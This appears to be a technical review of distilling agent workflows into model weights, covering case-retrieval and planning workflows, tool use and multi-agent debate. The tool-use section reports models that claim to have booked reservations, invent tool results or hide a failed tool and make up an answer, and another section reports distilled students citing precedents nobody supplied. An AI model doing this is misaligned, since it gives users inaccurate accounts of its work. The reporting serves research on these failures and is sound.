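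Draft-verify came from an automated search in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent wrote and tested 40 candidate workflows for text classification. Eight of these offered the best trade-offs between context and accuracy. Draft-verify used the least context of the eight, but it scored only 17% on the paper's version of the legal task. The most accurate workflow, which lists every possible label with an example of each, scored 45%. A stronger workflow might therefore have given Zhao and colleagues' student more to learn.

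The team trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 labelled examples for each task. The legal score, on the LawBench benchmark, is F1, which penalises both missing and extra charges. The reaction score is accuracy. The table includes two other training methods: GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and self-distillation from a teacher that sees the correct label, following *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026).

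| Model | Criminal charges (F1, %) | Reaction types (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.29 | 30.07 |
| Untrained, with the workflow | 60.22 | 79.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.44 | 90.01 |
| Teacher sees the correct label | 64.25 | 88.01 |
| Distilled from the workflow | 69.51 | 90.81 |
| Distilled, with the workflow added back | 68.41 | 83.62 |

The legal result is stronger because the distilled model beat the next-best method by more than 5 points. On reaction types, reinforcement learning reached almost the same accuracy without any workflow. Training on labelled reactions can therefore explain most of the jump from 30% to 91%.

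The distilled model also had the advantage of training on 10,000 labelled cases, while the workflow's bank in the test contained only earlier test questions and their labels. The fact that the distilled model beat the untrained model with the workflow therefore doesn't show that it carries out the procedure better.

The training bank may have leaked some answers too. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 examples, or 19,200 in all, almost two passes through the data. During the second pass, the bank would contain the current case and its label unless the software excluded that case.

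Zhao and colleagues evaluated each model every 15 steps and reported its highest test score. They did this for every method, so the practice doesn't obviously favour theirs, but it makes a 0.8-point margin on reaction types meaningless.

### When the workflow comes back

Adding the workflow back to the distilled model lowered its score by 1.1 points on charges and 7.2 on reactions, much as restoring a system prompt can do harm. In one legal case that shows how this can happen, two men who had been drinking fought a third man, and the fight triggered a heart attack that killed him that evening. The correct charge was negligent homicide.

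On its own, the distilled model named both intentional injury and negligent homicide, for an F1 of 0.67. With the workflow, the five most similar cases all involved intentional injury, so that became the draft answer. The five opposing cases concerned offences such as trespass, rape and theft, and none involved negligent homicide. The model answered "intentional injury" and scored zero.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the workflow interferes with reasoning the model has already learned. But in this example, the search also contributed to the problem, because it found no opposing case worth comparing. A larger bank or a better search might have made the workflow useful again.

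### Precedents that nobody supplied

Zhao and colleagues examined the reasoning the student produced without the workflow to find out what it had learned. They sampled 40 test questions at each of three stages of training and asked GPT-4o whether the reasoning cited at least one specific past case as evidence. General legal or chemical knowledge did not count.

| Distilled model | Early (%) | Middle (%) | Late (%) |
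|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 7.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Reaction types | 7.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

The model had no past cases in its context. The other two training methods never exceeded 7.5%. With 40 samples, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 77% and 96%, so the main finding holds despite the small sample.

The loss may explain why this happens. A teacher with ten labelled cases in its context gives a high probability to words like "in a similar case". The phrase fits almost any question, so the student can learn to produce it. The words that follow depend on the cases the search returned. The student can't see those cases, so it must recall one from training or make one up. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the student learned what reasoning from retrieved cases looks like, but not what the case bank contains.

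They don't report checking whether the cited cases exist. Some may be real cases from the training data, but no step in training verifies them. This is a serious problem in legal work, where readers would treat a cited precedent as evidence.

It is also unclear whether the citations improve accuracy. The reinforcement-learning model classified reactions almost as well while hardly ever citing a case. GPT-4o also recorded whether the reasoning compared at least two labels, which is closer to what the verify step is for, but the paper doesn't report those rates.

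Other methods may avoid the problem. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, a student's outputs did not leak teacher-only information more often as training progressed. However, agents trained with skill files sometimes refer to files that are no longer there.

### Plan and solve

The second workflow is for mathematics and has two steps:

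1. As planner, the model reads the problem and writes an outline of the solution. During training it also sees the reference solution.
2. As solver, the same model reads the problem and the outline, but not the reference solution, and works out the answer.

The teacher's context is the problem and the outline. When Zhao and colleagues tested the workflow itself, the planner had no reference solution.

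The outline is meant to help the teacher without making it so certain of the answer that it stops checking its work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, argues that a plan is safer than a full solution because it supplies the structure without the values, so the student is more likely to work out the same thing itself. The review cites an experiment in which teachers with different kinds of help trained smaller students. Students scored 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step without the calculations, 63.0 when it had no help, and 59.5 when it had only the final answer.

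The advantage can be small when a model teaches itself. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher either a full solution, averaging 657 tokens, or only the name of a suitable method, averaging 39. With Qwen3-8B, the student scored 1.6 points higher on three competition exams when the teacher saw only the name. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full solution worked better. Tian and colleagues prepared their hints once, before training. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their method with such fixed plans, so it is unclear whether running the planner throughout training adds anything.

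### An example: the coefficient of x¹⁰

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of planning with a problem from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad questions. Let f(x) = x + x² + x⁴ + x⁸ + …, where every exponent is a power of two. The task is to find the coefficient of x¹⁰ in f(f(x)). Substituting f into itself gives

f(f(x)) = f(x) + f(x)² + f(x)⁴ + f(x)⁸ + …

Each term contributes the number of ordered ways to write 10 as a sum of that many powers of two:

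- f(x) contributes 0, because 10 is not a power of two.
- f(x)² contributes 2, from 2 + 8 and 8 + 2.
- f(x)⁴ contributes 10. There are 4 ways to order 2, 2, 2, 4 and 6 ways to order 1, 1, 4, 4.
- f(x)⁸ contributes 28, the number of ways to order six 1s and two 2s.

The next term would need sixteen numbers, which add up to at least 16, so the answer is 0 + 2 + 10 + 28 = 40. Treating 2 + 8 and 8 + 2 as the same pair gives 39.

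The planner's outline specified that the two orders are distinct. The distilled student, working without the outline, checked whether they were distinct, correctly concluded that they were, and solved the problem in 7 of 8 attempts. A student whose teacher saw the reference solution failed all 8 attempts. In the published one, it treated the two orders as the same and answered 39.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An outline is supposed to leave the calculation to the solver, but this one already contains the counts 2, 10 and 28, so the teacher only had to add them up. The problem also comes from one of the test benchmarks, yet the paper says the student received "correct plan-based supervision on this problem" during training. If so, the 7 correct attempts don't show that the habit carries over to new problems.

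### The mathematics results

The team trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 problems and tested it on three competition exams and a tenth of OlympiadBench. The untrained model's scores are pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while the trained models' scores are pass@8, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Model | Metric | AIME24 | AIME25 | OlympiadBench | HMMT25 | Average |
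|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | pass@1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 55.9 | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| Untrained, with the workflow | pass@1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | pass@8 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 77.9 | 45.0 | 66.6 |
| Teacher sees the solution | pass@8 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 80.9 | 42.5 | 66.7 |
| Teacher told to be concise | pass@8 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| Distilled from the workflow | pass@8 | 79.2 | 61.7 | 83.8 | 53.3 | 69.5 |
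| Distilled, with the workflow added back | pass@8 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 79.9 | 53.3 | 69.1 |

Pass@1 and pass@8 scores can't be compared. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%, without any training. The rise from 25.6 to 69.5 therefore doesn't measure the effect of distillation, and the paper's tables don't give a pass@8 score for the untrained model.

The number of attempts can also change how useful a workflow appears. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimised workflow on LawBench. The workflow raised the share of cases solved by 25.1 percentage points with one attempt, but by only 3.0 points with 64 attempts. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving cases the model could sometimes solve without it.

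The trained models can be compared with one another, and the distilled model has the best average by about 3 points. It trails reinforcement learning on AIME24 and the solution-guided student on AIME25, so its lead comes from the other two tests. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Robert and Qader warn that rerunning the same model on such an exam with a different random seed can move its score by up to 15 points. Zhao and colleagues averaged four runs, which reduces this variation, but they again reported the best score reached during training.

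The untrained model's 23.3% on AIME24 is also surprisingly low. Tian and colleagues measured 75.3% for Qwen3-8B on the same exam, averaged over single attempts. The set-ups must differ greatly, perhaps in thinking mode or token limits. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for a direct answer, while the workflow had up to 4,096 more for its plan. Part of the workflow's 18-point gain may come from these extra tokens for reasoning.

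Another analysis was limited to problems that the untrained model solved only with the workflow. Without the workflow, the distilled model's pass rate on these problems was 85% higher in relative terms than the untrained model's. This fits the idea that the distilled model learned what the workflow provides, but a model tends to score higher when retested on problems chosen because it failed them, even without further training.

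Zhao and colleagues also report no control run with plans for the wrong problems. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found that a student can benefit more from the solution to a different problem than from the solution to its own. The distilled model may therefore have improved without learning to plan.

### Which workflows can be distilled

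The trained student receives only the task, so it can keep a workflow's benefit only if it can reproduce that benefit from the task and its weights. Zhao and colleagues use this principle to divide workflows into three classes.

| Class | Where the benefit comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully distillable | A better way of working through the task | Plan-solve, breaking a problem into steps, checking one's own answer |
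| Partly distillable | A procedure applied to outside material | Draft-verify with a bank of past cases |
| Not distillable | Information the model must obtain at the time | Live web search, running code, acting in a changing environment |

For the partly distillable class, they expect the student to learn the procedure but not the material. How well it then performs depends on how much it already knows about the subject.

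They also propose that, before training, the developer remove the privileged material from the workflow and measure how much of the workflow's advantage over the plain model remains. The workflow is a good candidate for distillation if most of the advantage remains, but it depends on outside information if the advantage disappears.

Plan-solve does fairly well on this test because it added 18 points without the reference solution, although the paper gives no score with the solution for comparison. Draft-verify would fail because the program answers directly when the bank is empty, so the workflow would lose its whole advantage. It would therefore belong in the third class, even though it produced the paper's clearest improvement over other training methods.

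The test goes wrong here because it treats all outside material alike. A bank of past cases stays much the same between training and use, so a model can learn from it which facts go with which charge. It can't learn the result of tomorrow's web search, which isn't available during training. Robert and Qader take a more useful criterion from robotics, that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will perceive in use. In one experiment they describe, a driving program with access to the exact road layout trained another that had only a camera. This worked because the second program could recover the layout from the camera image.

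Some workflows in the third class also contain habits that a model could learn. Kim, Seo and colleagues describe a question that depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original workflow repeated the question as its second search and didn't find the producer's page in any of 128 attempts. An improved workflow searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Training might teach a model to search this way, but the model would still need the search engine. Zhao and colleagues think a model could plausibly learn when to call a tool and how to phrase the request, but they didn't test this.

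The evidence for the classification is thin, with one workflow in each of the first two classes and none in the third. *Harness Policy Distillation* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, has since adapted the approach to a tool-using agent based on Qwen3-8B. The agent completed 3.09% of its tasks, the same as before training. Self-distillation from a teacher with privileged information reached 13.55% on the same tasks, and the paper's own method reached 22.98%, so the model was able to improve on them. The failure fits the prediction for the third class, but a different adaptation might have done better.

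## Tool-use routines

Zhao and colleagues expected that workflows relying on live information could not be distilled, and tool use is the simplest example. An agent decides it needs a tool, writes a call, waits while other software runs it, and uses the result. Training can teach a model these steps, but not the result that the other software returns.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. They had only a handful of example calls for each tool, so they had the model write its own training data:

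1. Put a few example calls to one tool in a prompt, and have the model insert similar calls into ordinary web text.
2. Run each call.
3. Keep a call only if its result makes the next few words easier to predict.
4. Train the model on the text with the surviving calls and their results inserted, but without the prompt.

As in context distillation, the model learns to do without the prompt what it first did with it. The difference is step 3, which checks each call instead of trusting the prompted model. It uses a weighted loss over the next five tokens,

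L(z) = −Σ w_k · log P(token k | z, earlier text)

where z is the extra text the model sees. The weights w_k are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so the nearest token counts most. A call passes if

min(L(nothing), L(call alone)) − L(call and result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. The wording of a call can itself give a hint about the next words. Comparing against the call alone ensures that the result adds something.

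Suppose the model inserts a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before "29" in the sentence "Of 1,400 participants, 400 (29%) passed", and the calculator returns 0.29. Using invented losses, the loss on "29" is 4.0 (a probability of about 2%) with no call, 3.9 (also about 2%) with the call alone, and 0.3 (about 74%) with both the call and its result. In each case, the other four tokens add 0.2 to the weighted total.

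- L(nothing) = 4.0/3 + 0.2 = 1.53
- L(call alone) = 3.9/3 + 0.2 = 1.50
- L(call and result) = 0.3/3 + 0.2 = 0.30

The result lowers the loss by 1.50 − 0.30 = 1.20, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0 but not one of 2.0.

In the real data, a call that correctly divided two temperatures for Venus scored 1.59. Another, which divided 85 patients by 23, their percentage of the total, scored −0.02. But the filter makes mistakes. A search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a 1971 hit single. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculations.

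When the trained model writes a tool call, the software pauses generation, runs the tool and inserts the result. Schick and colleagues also tested the model with tool calls blocked, which shows how much of the benefit comes from the weights alone. Scores are in percent.

| Test | GPT-J | Trained on web text without calls | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |
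| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 |

Most of the gain disappears without the tools. The small improvement that remains in arithmetic probably comes from practice on the calculator results in the training text.

The model learned when to use a tool less well than the table suggests. The software started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, so the model used a tool on 98% of the T-REx questions. When the marker had to be the single most likely token, the model used a tool on 40% of them and scored 47.8%. Under this stricter rule, it used a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in another set, WebQuestions, and did barely better than without tools. On T-REx, however, it chose sensibly, tending to skip the tool on questions it could already answer.

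### Distilling an agent that searches and writes code

Toolformer's training data contained only isolated calls, so the model never learned to use one result in the next call. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, trained on whole trajectories instead. Their teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, prompted to write a thought, then some Python code, then read the output, and repeat. The code could also search Wikipedia. The team ran the teacher on 3,000 questions, kept about 2,000 trajectories that ended in the right answer, and used them to train students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The loss is

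−Σ log P_student(thought_t, action_t | question, all earlier steps)

It leaves out the tools' outputs, so the student reads search results in training but doesn't practise writing them.

The training replaces only the worked examples in the prompt. The student's prompt still includes the instructions and the list of tools.

One of the team's two additions corrects a weakness in the teacher, which solved 79.2% of MATH-500 problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning but only 69.2% as an agent. As an agent, it often started calculating without a plan. The team therefore took the first step of an ordinary solution and had the agent continue from there. The student doesn't need this "first-thought prefix" at inference.

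The other addition works only at inference. At each step the student generates eight possible actions, and the software discards those that cause errors and picks one that gives the most common output. This vote is not trained into the weights and requires more computation.

The table gives average scores in percent on eight tests of factual and mathematical questions. The "reasoning text" students learned from the teacher's written solutions and had no tools.

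| Student size | Reasoning text | Reasoning text with retrieved passages | Untrained agent | Distilled agent | Distilled agent, both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

The distilled agents did best at every size, but they also had better tools during the test. At 7B, the agent beat the student trained on reasoning text even before its own training, so access to tools explains about half of the distilled agent's 6-point lead. The smallest models gained much more from training because they could rarely write a working tool call beforehand.

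Training on reasoning text still worked better on MATH-500, where it brought the 7B student to 72.6%, compared with 67.8% for the best agent result at that size. Some of these problems require more analysis than calculation. In one, the 3B agent's code produced a decimal when the answer had to be an exact angle in radians.

The first-thought prefix also made students search less often. A student can therefore learn to answer from memory as confidently as its teacher, even when it lacks the teacher's knowledge. For example, when a question depended on who founded geometry, a 3B agent trained with the prefix wrote "Euclid" from memory, while one trained without it looked the name up.

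### From a fixed repair workflow to a free-running agent

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in a fixed workflow prepares a model to work as an agent that chooses its own steps. In their workflow for fixing software bugs, the model finds the relevant file and edits it, either to repair the bug or to write a test that should fail before the repair and pass afterwards.

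A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained in three stages. The first used about 150 billion tokens, mostly based on GitHub issues and code changes. The second used another model's reasoning in two roles, writing patches and writing tests. The third used reinforcement learning on the edits themselves, with a reward of 1 if the edit worked when the tests were run and 0 otherwise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, the model solved 48.0% with one patch and one test per issue. It solved 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and software chose the patch that did best on the tests.

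The team then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as a free-running agent. Working the same way, the fine-tuned model solved 48.6% of the issues in a single attempt, compared with 62.3% for Claude.

To see what the workflow training contributed, Yang and colleagues trained the original Qwen model and a copy saved after each stage of it on the same agent trajectories. The copy from after all three stages needed 100 trajectories to match the original trained on all 5,016. It also kept solving more issues when allowed over 70 turns, whereas the original levelled off at around 50.

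It is less clear that the fixed workflow produced this head start. With 200 or more trajectories, the copy from the first stage did about as well as the fully trained model. The data for that stage included 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with reasoning and agent interactions, repeated four times. With the repeats, this text makes up more than half of the 150 billion tokens, so the model had already seen a good deal of agent behaviour. A run without that text would show how much the workflow contributed.

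Without any training on agent trajectories, the model did worse as an agent after reinforcement learning than before it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the workflow's input and output format.

### When tools change their names

Providers often change their tool interfaces, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes a case in which two servers offered tools with the same name, which froze the agent's software.

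*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by renaming their actions while keeping the tasks the same and describing what each action does. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent normally uses "search" and "click". AgentLM-14B, which was trained on agent trajectories, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. GPT-3.5, without that training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. In a similar test, a trained agent kept writing "click" after the environment's feedback listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions.

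Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of trajectories, did not collapse. It improved from 10.8 to 86.4 on a version of WebShop and still scored at least 80 under new names. In a simulated science laboratory, its 26-point gain shrank to 12 points with synonyms and 9 with meaningless names. The model had learned both the names and something about the task, and the proportions varied with the environment.

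The training method also affects tool use. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When tools had familiar names but descriptions that forbade their use, the fine-tuned model was more likely than the reinforcement-learning model to call them anyway. Both models did badly when the required order of two tools was reversed, even though the documentation gave the new order.

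Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, offer the newest remedy. They replace tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", so that the model has to read the descriptions. They also show it each training example with a second set of labels and add the term

KL(P(action | new labels) ‖ P(action | original labels))

to the loss. If the model picks the weather tool 90% of the time under the original labels and 60% under the new ones, this term pushes the 60% towards 90%. It compares the choice of tool, not the tokens that spell its name.

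AgentLM-7B's WebShop score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when synonyms replaced the action names. After the new training, it scored 76.0 with the synonyms. But when the names were swapped, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched, it scored zero both before and after training. The method therefore keeps a small adapter at inference that turns incoming action names into neutral labels.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B to call functions and tested it on changes it had not seen, such as misspelled requests and cheaper versions of a tool under new names. Accuracy is in percent.

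| Training and names | Original tools | Average over unseen changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, original names | 73.3 | 40.6 |
| Same model, neutral labels at inference | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| Trained on varied interfaces, neutral labels | 74.0 | 54.2 |
| Same, with the KL term | 74.9 | 56.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the neutral labels and the varied interfaces. The KL term adds about 2 points, based on one training run per row. On longer customer-service tasks with a larger model, ordinary reinforcement learning with the original names still scored highest under every kind of change, so the remedy may only help on short tasks.

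### Learning when not to call

Models also call tools they don't need. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France. Telling models that tools are expensive reduced the calls, but the models also skipped some necessary ones. Making one fewer call per task lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

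The models' activations contained the information needed to decide better when to use a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the activations before the model wrote anything and predict whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. Based on the prediction, the software started the model's reply with a sentence for or against using a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

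The classifier is an add-on, but training can also change how the model itself decides whether to call a tool. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize unnecessary calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a second model to judge each call and subtracts a penalty from the reward for unnecessary ones. The judge decides whether a competent model would need the tool, which may be the wrong standard for a small model that can't do arithmetic without one.

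In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) include attempts without tools in training and penalise redundant tool calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced tool calls by 18–25% and improved average performance by 7–10%. Unlike the prompts Sun and colleagues tried, this training made the model more selective without reducing its accuracy.

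### Calls to missing tools and invented results

A model may call a tool that doesn't exist, or answer as if such a tool had run. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors by tool-using models, includes cases where a model claims to have booked a reservation or looked up a live price when none of its tools could do so. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this by asking a model to use a tool it doesn't have. It counts even a direct answer as an error, because the answer should have come from the tool.

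Models may call tools they don't have because of how they learn to use tools. In the training trajectories, certain kinds of questions are followed by a tool call and then a result. The weights store this habit, but the list of available tools is in the context and can change. If the habit overrides the list, the model calls a tool that isn't available. This can also happen when a student model imitates an agent whose scaffold has more tools. Software that recognises the mistake returns an error. If the software doesn't stop the model, the model writes a result itself, because that is the most likely text after a call. It might correctly guess the answer to a calculation such as 400 / 1400, but it would have to make up a live price.

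Models don't always respond correctly to an error message. Lv and colleagues made a necessary tool fail permanently and provided no alternative, so the right response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The untrained Qwen model said this in 12.2% of cases. After 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories, it said this in only 0.2% and usually gave an answer without mentioning the error. The model trained with reinforcement learning often noted that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Every training problem had a solution, and the model was never rewarded for stopping without one.

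Adding trajectories with errors and renamed tools to the fine-tuning data raised the refusal rate from 0.2% to 99.6%. The examples that ended in a refusal caused the increase, since examples of recoverable errors alone raised the rate only to 1.7%. The model refused selectively, because its accuracy on three difficult but solvable kinds of task stayed within 10 points of its normal level.

These were simple map queries and sums in an artificial environment. Coding agents can be wrong about their surroundings in many more ways. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding trajectories, and in 32.3% of those that solved the task. It proposes checking each call against the actual environment before running it, which again puts part of the routine outside the weights.

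## Debate among several agents

Debate needs no outside tool, only several copies of a model. It usually goes like this:

1. Several agents answer the same question separately.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, then writes a revised answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The software takes a vote on the final answers.

*MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes this cooperative kind of debate from an adversarial kind, in which agents argue before a judge.

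With five agents and three rounds, debate takes 15 model calls instead of one, so training a single model to provide the same benefit would save a lot of computation. *MAGDi* (2024), an early attempt, recorded several teacher models' discussion of each problem as a graph whose nodes were the agents' individual pieces of reasoning. It added a graph neural network to the student so that the student would learn from the links between arguments as well as from the text.

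### AgentArk

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, trained on the text of the debates without the graph. Five copies of one model, such as Qwen3-32B, debated for up to three rounds on questions from three mathematics datasets and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Another model compared the final answers with the answer key, and the team kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, giving priority to cases where an agent corrected its own early mistake.

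The final dataset has about 342,000 questions and 2 million reasoning traces. The paper lists six traces per question and the same number of questions for all three source models. These figures are hard to reconcile with its rule of dropping questions that fewer than two agents got right.

The team tried three training strategies:

- **Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning.** The student learns to reproduce a correct trace and its final answer.
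- **Data augmentation.** A larger model picks up to three correct traces that solve the problem in different ways, and the student trains on all of them.
- **Process-aware distillation.** A second model, called a process reward model, learns to score individual steps. The student then writes its own solutions, and reinforcement learning favours those with high scores.

The process reward model learns by comparison. For a step that fits the debate's consensus, with score s⁺, and steps from other agents' reasoning, with scores s⁻, its loss is

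−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where τ controls how sharply it separates the scores. In the reinforcement learning stage, the student writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward depends on how far its score is from the group's average. If four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The reward comes from the scores alone, so a wrong solution with plausible steps can still do well.

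For an 8-billion-parameter student, this last strategy took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6 hours on one for plain fine-tuning.

### What the students gained

Luo and colleagues report that distillation improved on the single model by 4.8% on average and scored slightly below the full debate. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for students trained on Qwen3-32B's debates about GSM8K problems. The "answers only" students trained on the dataset's correct answers, without reasoning.

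| Student | Untrained | Answers only | Fine-tuning on traces | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

The paper recommends process-aware distillation, the only strategy tested that improved every student. But data augmentation did better for four of the five students and used far fewer resources. The averages also depend heavily on Gemma-7B. Without it, the mean gain from process-aware distillation is 1.2 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so chance alone moves a score near 88% by about 0.9 points, which is as large as Qwen3-8B's gain.

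After process-aware distillation on medical debates, Gemma-7B scored 63.4% on GSM8K, slightly more than after training on GSM8K itself. Its improvement may therefore have little to do with mathematical debate. The model probably learned something general, such as how to lay out a complete answer.

The paper also says that a larger process reward model matters more than a larger student, but its comparison doesn't support this. With a 0.6-billion-parameter student, reward models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters both gave an average of 42.63% on GSM8K.

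Gains on unfamiliar tasks averaged 1–3%. After process-aware distillation on GSM8K, the five students' MedMCQA scores rose by an average of 1.5 points. Training on GSM8K answers alone raised them by 1.2 points, so little of this gain can come from the debates. On QMSum, a test of summarising meetings, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 14.9 to 17.8. That score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a change in style or length could raise it.

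An AI judge also rated the students' reasoning. Their score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07 after process-aware distillation, and their score for finding errors rose from 1.97 to 2.78. These gains are the most direct evidence that students picked up habits from the debates, although a student can write "let me verify" without catching any mistakes. In the published example, an arithmetic problem about coloured eggs, all five debaters get the right answer, so the example doesn't show one debater correcting another.

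### How much of the benefit comes from debating

A debate includes a vote, and the vote may account for most of the improvement in accuracy over a single agent. If five agents each answer a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time without any discussion.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. More rounds of debate often made results worse. In the version where every agent reads every answer, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also found that accuracy on StrategyQA, a question-answering dataset, fell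 as agents debated for more rounds before voting.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent updates by counting answers. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of 6 votes for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which brings the totals to 9 and 6, or 60% again. A single debate can raise or lower the agent's accuracy, but the expected accuracy stays the same.

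The proof assumes that good arguments are no more persuasive than bad ones, which supporters of debate would dispute. In the experiments, however, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly the same from round to round.

Debate does better on some tasks. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models infer product attributes from text and images, debate scored 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote using the same number of calls. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used a judged debate to classify how pairs of statements in essays relate. Debating every pair scored 0.561 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the best single agent's 0.578. Debating only the 14% of pairs where the first model was least certain scored 0.585, but the researchers chose that cutoff using the test results.

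If voting provides most of the benefit, a developer can train a student on majority answers without any debate, as in the self-consistency filtering described earlier. But debate records may still be useful even when debate doesn't raise average accuracy. Choi and colleagues tried a version in which agents kept any correct answer they reached, which requires an answer key. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 83%, well above the majority vote. AgentArk similarly uses an answer key to keep only the debates that ended in a correct answer.

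### Equal budgets

Debating agents also write much more text than one agent, and more reasoning usually helps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same total limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that required combining several facts. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four models and two datasets.

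| Token limit | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

One hundred tokens are too few for useful reasoning with either approach. With more tokens, the single agent did at least as well as debate on average, although debate scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder dataset.

The theoretical argument is that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from:

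I(answer; context) ≥ I(answer; messages)

An ideal reader of the full context would therefore never do worse than one who sees only the messages. But real models read imperfectly, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, agents working in sequence beat the single agent.

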